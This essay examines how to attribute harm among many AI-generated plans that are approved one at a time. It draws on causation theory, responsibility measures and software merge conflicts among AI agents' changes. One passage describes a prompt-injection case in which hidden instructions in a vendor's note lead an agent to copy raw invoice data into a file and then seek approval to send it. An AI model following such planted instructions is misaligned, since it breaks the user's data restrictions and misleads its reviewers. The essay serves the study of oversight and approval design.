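# Tracing Harm to Particular Approvals When Many AI-Generated Plans Interact

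## Approved plans, audits after the fact, and harms with several causes

Attribution is the finding that a particular decision caused a harm, or caused a stated share of it. Courts and accident investigators have long made such findings, and epidemiologists do something similar when they estimate how many cases of a disease are due to smoking. AI systems that write plans for people to approve now raise the same problem. In a large organisation, one system may propose where to keep supplies while another proposes software changes, and employees accept or reject each proposal as it arrives. An *approved plan* is a proposal that a human or automated reviewer has accepted and that people or machines carry out.

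A harm caused by one bad plan is easier to trace than one that appears only when several approved plans are in force together or many small ones add up. Whether anyone can tie these combined harms to particular approvals depends partly on the evidence, especially on whether an investigator can run the events again with one plan left out (a *replay*). It also depends on what "caused" means when several plans contributed.

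### Review before, audit after

In *plan-by-plan review*, the usual arrangement, a reviewer reads a summary of each plan and approves or rejects it without considering the others. *Combination-level review* would judge a set of plans by their combined effect. If harm follows, an auditor may carry out a *retrospective audit* to find which earlier decisions led to it.

People seem to review a coding agent's plans more carefully than its individual commands. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97% of its requests to run single commands but reject 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company also hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, swapped one request for a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty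 or more requests. These are Anthropic's own figures, published to justify having an automated classifier review commands instead. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, but it still evaluates one action at a time, as the human reviewers did.

A summary can also omit the fact that makes an action a violation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user allows it to send only summary totals to an outside accountant. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks permission to send the accountant that file. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but sending the file would break the user's rule because of the data copied into it several steps earlier.

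The same researchers had 80 volunteers judge twelve requests each, half of them violations. Volunteers with an ordinary prompt approved 55.0% of the violations. Those who saw the user's original restriction and a complete log of events approved 32.5%, and those who saw the same facts arranged around a short statement of the combined consequence approved 24.2%. The difference between the log and the statement may be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better with the statement to 3.8 points worse, and the researchers did not preregister the analysis. Most of the improvement over the ordinary prompt came from giving volunteers the facts, not from how the facts were arranged.

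### Two plans and one hospital

Suppose plan A cuts how much of a drug a hospital keeps on site overnight, and plan B moves patients who need that drug to the same hospital. Neither plan does harm alone, but together they leave patients without treatment. We can put that harm at 100 on whatever scale the hospital uses.

| | Without plan B | With plan B |
|---|---|---|
| **Without plan A** | 0 | 0 |
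| **With plan A** | 0 | 100 |

This is an *interaction harm*: it occurs when two or more plans operate together and would not occur from any one of them alone. Epidemiologists have a standard measure for it, which VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, set out step by step. Take the effect of both factors together, compared with neither. Subtract the effect of each factor on its own. What is left is the interaction term:

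harm with both − harm with A only − harm with B only + harm with neither = 100 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 100.

A reviewer cannot work out that number from plan A alone. Everything they could learn about A by itself is in the left-hand column of the table, where both entries are 0. A second hospital might keep a spare supply across the road, which would make its bottom right cell 0 as well. Its left-hand column would be the same, so a reviewer who knew everything about plan A alone could not tell the two hospitals apart.

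In real cases, each cause often does some harm on its own. VanderWeele and Knol use data on lung cancer in which the risk was 1.1 per thousand for people with neither exposure, 6.7 for asbestos alone, 9.5 for smoking alone and 45.0 for both. Asbestos alone adds 5.6 per thousand and smoking alone adds 8.4, while their interaction adds another 29.9 for people with both exposures. Studying each exposure separately would therefore have missed about two thirds of the added risk. They also warn that the size and direction of an interaction depend on the scale. If we multiply risks instead of adding them, the same data show a joint effect slightly smaller than expected. For harms counted in patients or money, adding usually makes more sense because it tracks how much harm an intervention would prevent.

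Spera (2026) formalizes the hospital table in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proving that two agents can together reach a forbidden state that neither can reach alone if the state requires something from each. Spera, who works at a company and has a provisional patent on the method, concedes that the underlying observation is not new. The paper's more informative finding is that 42.6% of 900 sampled task records from public benchmarks for tool-using agents included a step that needed several earlier results at once. Joint dependence is therefore common in this kind of work, though the figure does not measure how often it causes harm.

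### Contribution, share and fault

An auditor reviewing the hospital's bad night afterward can ask which plans contributed to the harm (contribution), how much each contributed (share), and whether approving them was a mistake given what the reviewers could know (fault). These questions are easy to confuse.

Contribution is the easiest to establish here. The *but-for test* counts something as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. Plans A and B both pass, because removing either one reduces the harm to 0.

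Each plan's share of the harm is already hard to assign. By the but-for test, each plan accounts for the full 100, so the shares add up to 200 for a harm of 100. The auditor could avoid the double count by choosing a different *baseline*, the alternative course of events to compare with the actual one. If the baseline is a hospital where A is already in force, B adds all 100, and if B was there first, A does. The table gives no reason to prefer either baseline, which is partly why formal rules for dividing blame exist.

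Judging fault requires facts that are not in the table. Suppose A came first, and its reviewer read, correctly, that the site had hardly used the drug at night for a year. B came two months later, when the cut in stock was on file and B's reviewer could have looked it up. The two plans contributed in the same way, yet approving A looks reasonable and approving B looks careless. If B's reviewer had not been given access to the file, approving B might look reasonable too, even though B's contribution would be the same.

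Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, formalize this separation. They distinguish being a cause from having a degree of responsibility, and both from blame, which depends on what the person knew before acting or, in many legal arguments, should have known. If a doctor gives a patient a drug that kills him, the treatment caused the death, but perhaps the doctor is not to blame if he had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. In another example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and none of them knows which one has the only rifle with live bullets. The marksman with that rifle caused the death and bears full responsibility for it in their sense, but each of the ten, including the nine who did not cause the death, carries a blame of one tenth.

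Not everyone would agree that the nine who fired blanks are responsible. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) treats causing an outcome as necessary but not sufficient for being liable or morally responsible for it, with a complication for employers who answer for their staff. The disagreement matters for audits. A reviewer who approves a reckless plan that happens to cause no harm is rather like a marksman who fired a blank, and an auditor who works backwards from harm will never find that approval.

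Another reason to keep fault separate from contribution is that auditors know how things turned out. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with the results. The students rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated the first of those experiments with a preregistered design and 692 participants, compared with 20 in the original, and found the bias again. An auditor who has just shown that an approval contributed to a disaster is badly placed to judge whether the approval was sensible. A partial remedy would be to have someone else judge it from the original summary, without being told the outcome.

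Even then, "what the reviewer could know" is hard to define. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, every fact in the consequence statement was also in the chronological log. Before calling the approval a mistake, an auditor has to decide whether a volunteer who missed the file's origin in a crowded log counts as having known about it.

### Forty plans and one reserve

*Cumulative harm* builds up from many contributions, each too small to matter alone. Suppose 40 plans each need 3% of a safety reserve, such as a hospital's emergency fuel, and the harm is the reserve running out. The first 33 plans use 99% of the reserve, leaving 1% for the 34th, which needs 3%.

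If the plans had stopped at the 34th approval, it seems to me that this approval would not differ from the first in contribution or share. Without any one of the 34, the reserve would have held with 1% to spare, so all of them pass the but-for test. Each also used the same amount of fuel. The 34th has its number only because of the order in which the proposals arrived.

The summary can determine whether reviewers see different situations. If it gives the remaining balance, the first reviewer sees a full reserve, while the 34th sees a plan that needs 3% when only 1% is left, and approving that plan is plainly a mistake. If the summary gives only the plan's own use, the two approvals look identical, and it is hard to fault one without faulting the other.

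But six more plans followed. Together, the 40 plans require 120% of the reserve. Without any one of them, the rest still require 117%, so the reserve runs out anyway. This is *overdetermined harm*, in which there are more contributions than the harm needs and removing any single one would not prevent it. An auditor who applied the but-for test to each approval in turn would clear all 40. The reserve was already empty when the last six plans drew on it, but because of those six, removing any one of the first 34 would no longer save it. At least seven plans would have to be removed for the reserve to last.

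Chockler and Halpern give the example of an 11-person vote. If the result is 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive. If it is 11–0, no single vote is decisive, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody elected the winner. They therefore ask whether a vote would have been decisive if some of the others had gone differently, and they lower the voter's degree of responsibility as the number of required changes rises, to one sixth in the 11–0 case.

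Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulate a case close to the reserve. Fifty purchasing agents may each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company tolerates $250,000 of exposure in a trading day. An alert about rising prices then gives them all a reason to buy at once. Every purchase passed its own check, but the agents' combined exposure exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit. Exposure stayed within the limit with ten agents and reached 48 times the limit with a thousand.

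The simulation also included a shared ledger that charged each purchase against one running balance before the purchase went ahead. No run with the ledger broke the limit, but the ledger admitted only 14% of the purchases in the rush, and it works only as well as its estimates of what each purchase might lose. It makes attribution considerably easier because it shows the balance to whoever makes the decision, so any override is an identifiable act by someone who could see the total.

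### The number of combinations

For a reserve, one number summarises all the earlier plans. The hospital has no such number, so a reviewer who wanted to catch A and B in advance would have to compare plans with each other. With 1,000 approved plans, there are 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs, and checking them at one minute each would take about four years of full-time work. Some harms need three plans, and checking all 166,167,000 triples at the same pace would take nearly 1,400 years.

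These counts exaggerate the problem somewhat, because most pairs don't interact and software engineers have found ways to cover many combinations with relatively few tests. An auditor also has an advantage over the reviewer: the harm has already happened, at a known site and with a known drug, so the search can start from the plans that involved either one. This helps more when the plans affected each other through something as visible as a drug cupboard than when they did so through prices or other agents' later choices.

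### The problem of many hands

Political theorists knew of this difficulty long before people delegated planning to software. Dennis Thompson called it the *problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. He thought that blaming whoever is at the top, or the institution as a whole, distorts the idea of responsibility. He preferred to keep asking what each person caused and whether they acted willingly.

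He returned to the problem in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), where he argues that individuals can be held responsible more often than people expect if we describe the outcome narrowly enough. There may be no individual who caused "the environmental harm from a massive oil spill", but particular people skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. He also limits the excuse of ignorance, because some patterns of failure are so common that a competent official should expect them even without foreseeing the specific act. On that view, the reviewer of plan B could be at fault without having known about plan A. It might be enough that the reviewer knew that stock levels change and that nobody had checked them.

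Thompson accepts that even after everyone has received their due share of blame, the harm can be larger than all the individual faults put together. A related term in the AI literature, *responsibility gap*, describes a harm for which no single party meets the conditions for being responsible. Thompson proposes naming people in advance who must answer for how the organisation works. For approvals, that would mean naming someone to answer for the decision to review plans one at a time.

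*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) draws instead on company law, where liability can fall on the firm as a single entity without anyone sorting out which employee did what. This would help the hospital's patients, who could claim compensation without waiting for an auditor to choose between A and B. Thompson objects that if only the organisation is responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused. The hospital would also still not know which of the two approvals it should have refused.

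## Three factories and one lake: rules for dividing blame

Three factories stand on the shore of a lake. Factories A and B each release 10 kg of a pollutant into the water, and factory C releases 5 kg. The fish die if the lake receives 15 kg or more, and it has received 25 kg. Polluted water is a standard example in the study of causation, and this version has few enough possibilities to list them all.

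| Factories that release | Pollutant in the lake | Fish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 kg | live |
| C | 5 kg | live |
| A | 10 kg | live |
| B | 10 kg | live |
| A and C | 15 kg | die |
| B and C | 15 kg | die |
| A and B | 20 kg | die |
| A, B and C | 25 kg | die |

Any two of the factories can kill the fish together, but none can alone. The harm is overdetermined, as when 40 plans empty the hospital's fuel reserve. If we treat each release as an approved plan, an auditor has three approvals to judge and several rules to choose from.

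### Which releases were causes

By the but-for test, none of the three factories caused the fish to die. The lake would have received 15 kg without A's release, 15 kg without B's, and 20 kg without C's, and the fish would have died in each case. Each manager can truthfully say that holding back would not have saved the fish, and a scheme that charged each factory for the difference its own release made would collect no money.

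H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré worked out a fix for this in their study of causation in the law, and Richard Wright later developed it under the name NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a release is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual releases that was enough to kill the fish. A and C total 15 kg, which is enough. Without A, only 5 kg remain, which is not enough, so A is a cause. The same pair makes C a cause, and the pair of B and C makes B one.

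*Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* (Hiller and Heitzig, 2021) gives the example of five people who push a car off a cliff when three could have moved it. None of the pushes is a cause under the but-for test, but all five are under NESS, which is surely closer to what a court would want.

NESS depends heavily on the word "sufficient". Halpern (2014) complains in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that informal definitions leave readers to work out what counts as a sufficient condition. Sufficiency is easy to judge for the lake, since 15 kg is enough and 14 kg is not. At the hospital, cutting the night stock and moving the patients there were together sufficient for harm only if nobody kept a spare supply across the road. An auditor would have to know which other such facts to include.

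### Causes and parts of causes

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl deal with this vagueness by requiring a written model before anyone asks about causes. The model has a variable for each event and equations that describe how the variables depend on each other. For the lake, let A, B and C each equal 1 if that factory releases and 0 if it doesn't. The fish die when 10A + 10B + 5C is at least 15.

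Under the 2001 and 2005 versions of their definition, the auditor may suppose that other factories had acted differently and then apply the but-for test. If B had not released, the lake would receive 15 kg with A and 5 kg without it, so the deaths would depend on A, which makes A a cause. Similar suppositions make B and C causes.

Some suppositions have to be ruled out, or almost anything could count as a cause. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl set out the definition and aim, roughly, to allow only suppositions that do not interfere with the causal process actually under way. That restriction proved difficult to state precisely. In one awkward case, a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2, and the two people who voted for the loser are not causes of the victory. They become causes if there is also a third candidate who gets no votes, because we can then suppose that eight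 of the winner's supporters had switched to the third candidate. That would make the count 9–2–8, and if one of the loser's two voters had also switched to the third candidate, the election would have been tied.

Halpern uses this example in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) to support a stricter rule. The auditor may hold other variables fixed while removing a release, but only at the values they actually had. B and C did release, so the auditor cannot suppose otherwise when testing A. Removing A alone still leaves 15 kg, so A on its own is not a cause.

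The auditor may also remove several releases at once. Without A and B, the lake receives 5 kg and the fish live, so A and B together are a cause. The same is true of A and C, and of B and C. All three together are not a cause, because the definition excludes any group if removing a smaller group within it would also save the fish. Each factory is therefore only *part of a cause*.

The 2015 definition separates two situations that the earlier versions treat alike. If the fish died only at 25 kg, every release would pass the but-for test and each factory would be a cause by itself. At 15 kg, the factories release more than enough to kill the fish, and the definition reflects that surplus. It also suggests that the natural finding for an auditor here is about a pair of approvals, because "approving A and B killed the fish" is true on this definition and "approving A killed the fish" is false.

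Better records can change the verdict. Suppose A released on Monday, B on Tuesday and C on Wednesday. The fish died on Tuesday, when the total reached 20 kg, so they were already dead when C released its waste. Halpern handles a similar problem in which two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. Halpern adds variables for whose rock hit the bottle.

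For the lake, we can add a variable for whether C's release killed any fish, whose actual value was 0. If we hold it at 0 and remove A, the fish live, because B's 10 kg is not enough to kill them and we have stipulated that C's release kills none. A is therefore a full cause, and so is B by the same reasoning, while C is no longer even part of a cause. An auditor with dated records would clear C, but one with only the week's totals would treat all three factories alike.

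### How much each factory contributed

The degree of responsibility proposed by Chockler and Halpern comes closer to dividing the harm than a list of causes does. An action's degree is 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the smallest number of changes to other people's actions that would make it decisive. A would have been decisive if B had not released, so *k* = 1 and A's degree is 1/2. B and C also get 1/2. In the case of the 40 plans and the fuel reserve, six other plans would have to be removed before any one plan became decisive, so each plan's degree is 1/7.

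Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people assign responsibility. The three factories' degrees add up to 1.5, and those of the 40 plans to almost 6, so the degrees are not shares of the blame.

The measure also misses some differences between contributors. If the releases were 20, 10 and 10 kg, A could have killed the fish alone, while B and C would have had to act together. All three would still have a degree of 1/2, because each needs just one change to become decisive. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) uses an abstract three-player example to make this criticism, that the degree depends on the smallest group that matters to each player and ignores how many such groups the player belongs to. The same paper notes in the measure's favour that the degree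 is meant to be comparable across cases. A rule for dividing a single harm only compares the parties within that case.

The paper's alternative uses the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. For every order in which the factories could release one after another, the method assigns the whole harm to the factory whose release brings the total to 15 kg. Each factory's share of the harm is its average across all the orders.

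| Order | Factory that brings the total to 15 kg |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

Each factory appears twice in six orders, so each gets 1/3. In general, with *n* contributors and *v*(*S*) for the harm done when only the group *S* acts, contributor *i* receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

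where the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves *i* out. For A, only the groups {B} and {C} make the last bracket 1, and each has a weight of 1/6. With releases of 20, 10 and 10 kg, the same calculation gives A 2/3 and the others 1/6 each, so it does register A's greater power.

The shares always add up to the whole harm, which removes the double count at the hospital. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each plan 50. This weights both orders equally without establishing which one is the correct baseline.

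The last rule divides blame by the volume of pollutant released, so A and B each get 40% and C gets 20%. Courts have used market share in much the same way. Hiller and Heitzig discuss the equivalent rule for greenhouse gases, which divides responsibility by past emissions. They grant that it is easy to compute and to explain to the public, but object that it does not carry over to other problems and that it is linear, while some damage occurs suddenly at a threshold.

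The lake has such a threshold. C released half as much as A, but either spill could combine with one other to reach a fatal amount. If a fourth factory spilled 0.1 kg, its spill would not tip any group over the threshold, so it would not be a cause under NESS and its Shapley value would be 0. Division by volume would still assign it about 0.4% of the harm.

| Rule | A | B | C | Question it answers |
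|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | no | no | no | Would the fish have lived without this release? |
| NESS | yes | yes | yes | Was this release needed in some set that was enough to kill the fish? |
| Halpern-Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | cause | cause | cause | Could this release have been decisive if others had acted differently? |
| Halpern-Pearl, 2015 | part of a cause | part of a cause | part of a cause | Does it belong to a smallest group whose removal saves the fish? |
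| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | How far was this release from being decisive? |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | How much did it add, averaged over every order? |
| Division by volume | 40% | 40% | 20% | How much of the pollutant came from here? |

The rules mostly give different results because they address different questions, so an auditor should pick the question first. Someone deciding which permit to withdraw needs to know which removals would have saved the fish, and in this case removing any two permits would have. Dividing the bill for restocking the lake requires shares that add up to 100%, which only the Shapley value and the volumes provide.

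Hiller and Heitzig prefer to measure how far a choice raised the probability of harm. They don't assign probabilities to what other people will do, because that would give everyone an excuse. A soldier in a firing squad could otherwise say that somebody else was almost certain to shoot, and a reviewer could say the same about the next reviewer. *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (Hiller, Israel and Heitzig, 2021) lists properties that such a score ought to have and finds that those setting a minimum for one member's contribution conflict with those setting a maximum, so a perfect score may not exist.

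### When nobody could have prevented it

Now suppose there are only two factories, A and B, that each releases 10 kg, and that the fish still die if the total reaches 15 kg. Both releases are necessary, so both pass the but-for test. As in the hospital case, the test gives grounds for blaming both factories, even though neither released enough to kill the fish alone.

It doesn't, under the definition used by Pavel Naumov, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and his co-authors. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) explains that someone is responsible for a harm if they had a strategy that would have prevented it *no matter what anyone else did*. Each factory had such a strategy, which was to keep its 10 kg, so both are responsible.

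If each factory has 20 kg and they decide at the same moment, A cannot guarantee that the fish live, because B might release, and B is in the same position. Whoever releases, the fish die and nobody is responsible. This is a responsibility gap, which the paper defines as the set of outcomes where somebody has broken the rule against killing the fish but no one meets the condition for being responsible. By this definition, the original lake is also in the gap if all three factories decide at once, because any two can kill the fish without the third.

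The definition is demanding, and one result looks plainly wrong. If A releases its 20 kg and B releases nothing, A alone kills the fish but is not responsible, because B *might* have released. Under the but-for test, A would be responsible. The definition rests on the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise, whose usual source is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, acknowledge that Frankfurt himself constructed cases in which the principle fails.

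Other definitions leave smaller gaps. In *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023) distinguish bringing a result about, allowing it when one could have avoided it given what the others did, and belonging to a coalition that brings it about. They take the last, *contributive* responsibility, from the philosophers Braham and van Hees. All three factories on the original lake are responsible in that sense, so whether the lake has a gap depends on which definition the auditor uses.

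Still, a strict definition is useful for designing an approval process, because it identifies who had the power to stop a harm. Naumov and his co-authors look at several ways to make sure that somebody has that power.

**Deciding in sequence.** Suppose A decides first and B second, with 20 kg each, and B sees what A chose. If A holds back and B releases, B is responsible because B could have saved the fish. The gap shrinks from three outcomes to the two in which A releases. Jiang and Naumov compare this with give-way signs, which settle in advance which driver has to wait. Sequence helps because the later party knows the earlier choice. Plan-by-plan review loses this benefit, since a reviewer who decides on Tuesday without looking at Monday's approvals might as well be deciding at the same time as Monday's reviewer.

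**Higher-order responsibility.** If A goes first and releases, nobody can then save the fish. But A could have held back, and then B would have been responsible for any deaths. A is therefore *second-order responsible*, meaning responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. Jiang and Naumov give the example of a conference paper that nobody reviewed. The reviewer is at fault if the programme chair assigned one; otherwise, the chair is responsible for the lack of a responsible reviewer.

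They prove that when *n* parties decide in turn, once each, somebody is always responsible at some order no higher than *n*, though that party may not deserve the blame. On the original lake, with A, B and C deciding in that order and all releasing, nobody is responsible in the ordinary sense. A and B are second-order responsible, since either could have held back and left the outcome in C's hands, but C is not. If C goes first and B last, B is the one who is not second-order responsible. The amounts released are the same in both cases, and a change in sequence is a weak reason to treat B differently. The conference chair is a better candidate for blame, because assigning reviewers was the chair's job.

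Mohsen and Naumov describe three factories and three lakes. Each factory must dump its waste in one of the two lakes it can reach, and two loads in one lake kill the fish there. If all three choose at once, none can guarantee a safe result. Choosing in turn helps only partly, because the second factory can leave the third with no safe lake. If one company controls the second and third factories, it can always send their loads to the two lakes the first factory didn't use, so it is responsible whenever fish die. Joining the first two factories instead doesn't ensure that someone is always responsible, because they can still leave the third with no safe lake, and when it has one, they can't make the third factory choose it.

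For approvals, this is a reason to give one reviewer all the plans that compete for the same thing, and to choose the groups carefully. An organisation that grouped its plans by department might well put the wrong ones together.

**Peer oversight.** A single responsible party can make mistakes or go rogue, so Mohsen and Naumov define *k-oversight*, which requires at least *k* parties to be responsible for every harmful outcome. Closing the gap requires only *k* = 1. In their larger example, six factories dump in turn, four loads kill a lake, and one AI agent makes every choice. A suitable split of the six choices between two agents lets each one keep all the lakes safe, whatever the other does. They prove that if some division of the decisions achieves *k*-oversight, a division among only *k* agents can too, and they give an efficient algorithm for finding one. The result assumes that someone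 can draw the full diagram of choices and outcomes in advance, which nobody could have done for the hospital's plans.

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, treat shared responsibility as a defect because it lets people pass the blame around in a circle. In their example, Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. Either could have made the bill law, so both are responsible for its failure. Naumov and Tao prove that when parties decide in turn, the only way to prevent this overlap is to have one party, a dictator, make the final decision alone. The dictator can be fixed from the start or selected by the others' choices. With only two parties, the dictator must be fixed from the start.

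Braham and van Hees found a similar drawback to avoiding gaps, which they call *responsibility voids*. They study committees that judge an option on several criteria. Each member may find the option unacceptable on some criterion, even though a majority finds that it passes every one. Hardly any member can guarantee an outcome, so they ask whether a member took the most effective action available to prevent it. According to Jiang and Naumov's account of the result, a procedure of this kind that avoids both voids and fragmentation (roughly, the splitting of responsibility among members) must be a dictatorship.

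An organisation therefore has to choose which problem it would rather have. Overlap seems better to me for preventing harm, since two reviewers who can each refuse a bad plan give two chances to stop it. But if harm happens anyway, the auditor has two people to fault, and each blames the other.

### One history and a choice of baseline

In practice, an auditor would struggle to fill in a table like the one at the start of this section. Each plan can be present or absent, so *n* plans have 2ⁿ combinations, and the Shapley value may require the outcome of each. The three factories have eight combinations, 40 plans have about 1.1 trillion, and for 1,000 plans the number has 302 digits. The auditor can observe only one row of the lake's table, the one in which all three factories released.

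We could fill in the other seven only because we knew that pollutant adds up and that 15 kg is fatal. A rule like that saves a lot of work. For example, the 40 plans that drew on the fuel reserve used equal amounts, so each has a Shapley value of 1/40 and the auditor doesn't need to replay anything. Without such a rule, the auditor has to rerun the system or guess. Sampling some of the possible orders reduces the number of runs, but each run still requires a restartable system.

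Small measurement errors can also matter a great deal near a threshold. If C had released 4 kg instead of 5, A and C together would have reached only 14 kg. A and B would then both pass the but-for test, and C's Shapley value would fall from 1/3 to 0, while its share by volume would fall only from 20% to about 17%. An auditor who cannot measure C's release to the nearest kilogram cannot tell whether C contributed to the deaths, except under the volume rule, which ignores the threshold.

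Even with perfect measurements, we would still have to choose a baseline. All the calculations so far compare a release with no release, but "without plan A" could equally mean a smaller plan, or whatever the hospital would have done instead. In an example from Halpern, one company dumps 100 kg, another dumps 60 kg, and 80 kg is enough to kill the fish. Under the older definitions, whether the second company is a cause depends on how much the first could have dumped. The second is a cause if the first could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kg, but not if the first could only have dumped all or nothing.

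In the 2014 paper, Halpern says that there need not be one right model, and that the definition usefully moves the argument to which model describes the world better. That is reasonable for a theory of causation, but in an audit it gives whoever chooses the model a good deal of control over the verdict.

Suppose that each of the two factories releasing 10 kg had a permit for 8 kg. Each release caused the deaths if we compare it with releasing nothing, but not if we compare it with obeying the permit. The fish would still have died if one factory had kept to its limit, when the lake would have received 18 kg, or if both had, when it would have received 16 kg. On that second baseline, the approvals that caused the deaths were the two permits.

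## Software changes that pass their tests separately and fail together

Programmers can replay events with any set of approvals left out, which the lake's auditor could not do. Most software projects keep every change to their code in a *version control* system, usually Git, with a record of who made it and when. An engineer can remove a particular change, rebuild the program and run the tests to see what it would have done without that change. The baseline is also less open to argument, because the system keeps the earlier code.

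Suppose an online shop's program has a function called `get_price`. Change A renames it `fetch_price` and updates every existing line that uses it. Change B, written the same afternoon, adds a discount page that calls `get_price`. Each change passes its tests against that morning's code, and a reviewer approves both. Git combines (*merges*) them without an error because they touch different lines. The discount page then calls a function that no longer exists, and the program fails.

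As in the hospital example, neither change causes a failure alone, but the two together do. Git stops a merge only for a *textual conflict*, in which two changes edit the same lines or one edits a file that the other deletes. In many programming languages, the renamed function would get past Git but stop the merged code from compiling. *Semantic conflicts* are harder to catch because the merged program compiles and runs but does the wrong thing. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example in which one change makes a pricing service store the prices it looks up and clear a stored price whenever the existing update function changes that price. Another change adds a bulk update that writes directly to the database. When a bulk update lowers a price from 100 to 80, the service still returns the stored price of 100.

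### Testing combinations before they merge

*Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani et al., 2019) measured how often approved changes clashed at Uber, where thousands of engineers worked on shared code. It counted a *real conflict* when the newest change worked alone and the changes ahead of it worked together, but combining them all broke the program. The chance of a real conflict was 5% with two pending changes to the same part of the code and 40% with 16. That is somewhat lower than the 54% expected if each of the 15 earlier changes had an independent 5% chance of clashing with the newest.

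In one week before Uber changed its process, the main copy of its iPhone code passed all its checks only 52% of the time, though conflicts between changes may not have caused every failure. The automated tests that ran before a merge checked each change separately, as a reviewer does when approving plans one at a time.

A queue can catch these failures by testing each change on top of everything accepted before it. But with a thousand changes a day and half an hour of tests for each, the last one would wait more than 20 days. Uber's system, SubmitQueue, therefore tests several possible combinations of changes at once. If changes 1 and 2 are waiting, it can test change 1 on the current code while also testing 1 and 2 together, in case change 1 passes, and 2 without 1, in case change 1 fails. After change 1 passes or fails, the system uses the matching run to decide whether to accept change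 2 and discards the other.

Preparing for every outcome takes 7 runs for three changes and 2ⁿ − 1 for *n* changes, but only *n* of those runs matter. A statistical model trained on past changes picks the runs most likely to matter, and a separate analysis identifies which parts of the program each change affects, so that unrelated changes can go through in parallel. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues report that the main code had passed its checks continuously since the launch. According to *CI at Scale* (2025), the system now handles tens of thousands of changes a month, and Uber has since cut the computing it needs by 53%.

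If A and B conflict, the queue rejects whichever arrived later, so the order of arrival determines the baseline. This hardly matters at Uber, where the rejected author can correct a line and resubmit. The rule would be much harder to defend if the later party lost a factory because of the rejection.

A queue also protects only against failures that its tests can detect. Before one launch of Uber's rider app, engineers merged hundreds of changes within minutes. Each change had passed its tests, but together they made the app substantially slower. The engineers took several hours to narrow the cause down to a short list of changes. New changes kept making the problem worse, and the engineers had to block further merges while they looked. SubmitQueue would have prevented this only if one of its tests had measured speed.

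### Conflicts among changes written by AI agents

AI coding agents usually submit their work as *pull requests*, proposals to merge changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests and found that 79.4% were open at the same time as another one in the same project. They tried to merge one overlapping pair from each of 747 projects, and could still attempt the merge for 716. Merging produced a textual conflict in 19.8% of the pairs from the same agent and 41.7% of the pairs from different agents. Only 0.5% of all overlapping pairs came from different agents, so the lower rate is the typical one. In about 42% of the conflicts, one request edited a file that the other deleted, or both created the same file with different contents.

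In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) tried merging each agent's pull request into the project's main code, and 27.67% of 107,026 requests conflicted. They left out requests that maintainers had already merged, so the rate for all agent requests is probably lower. The rate was about 10% for requests of around two lines and nearly 30% for those of around 25 lines.

Textual conflicts are easy for an auditor because Git finds them before the merge and lists the conflicting files. A later audit would have to explain the changes that merge cleanly and then fail, and much less evidence exists about those.

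Xia and colleagues collected 417 pairs of past changes to Django, a framework for building websites. They had AI agents write each change again separately, merged the results and ran the tests. Only 1 of 834 runs produced a failure that neither change caused alone. They also built tasks in which one change altered a function that the agent's change had to use, and 97% of 108 runs failed.

The researchers point out that neither figure estimates how often this happens in ordinary work. Human reviewers had already accepted the Django changes and may have removed any incompatibilities, while the constructed tasks had an incompatibility built in. A short message describing the other change rescued 82% of the constructed runs, so most of the failures came from not knowing about it. That message was accurate and described a finished change, which agents working in parallel usually can't count on.

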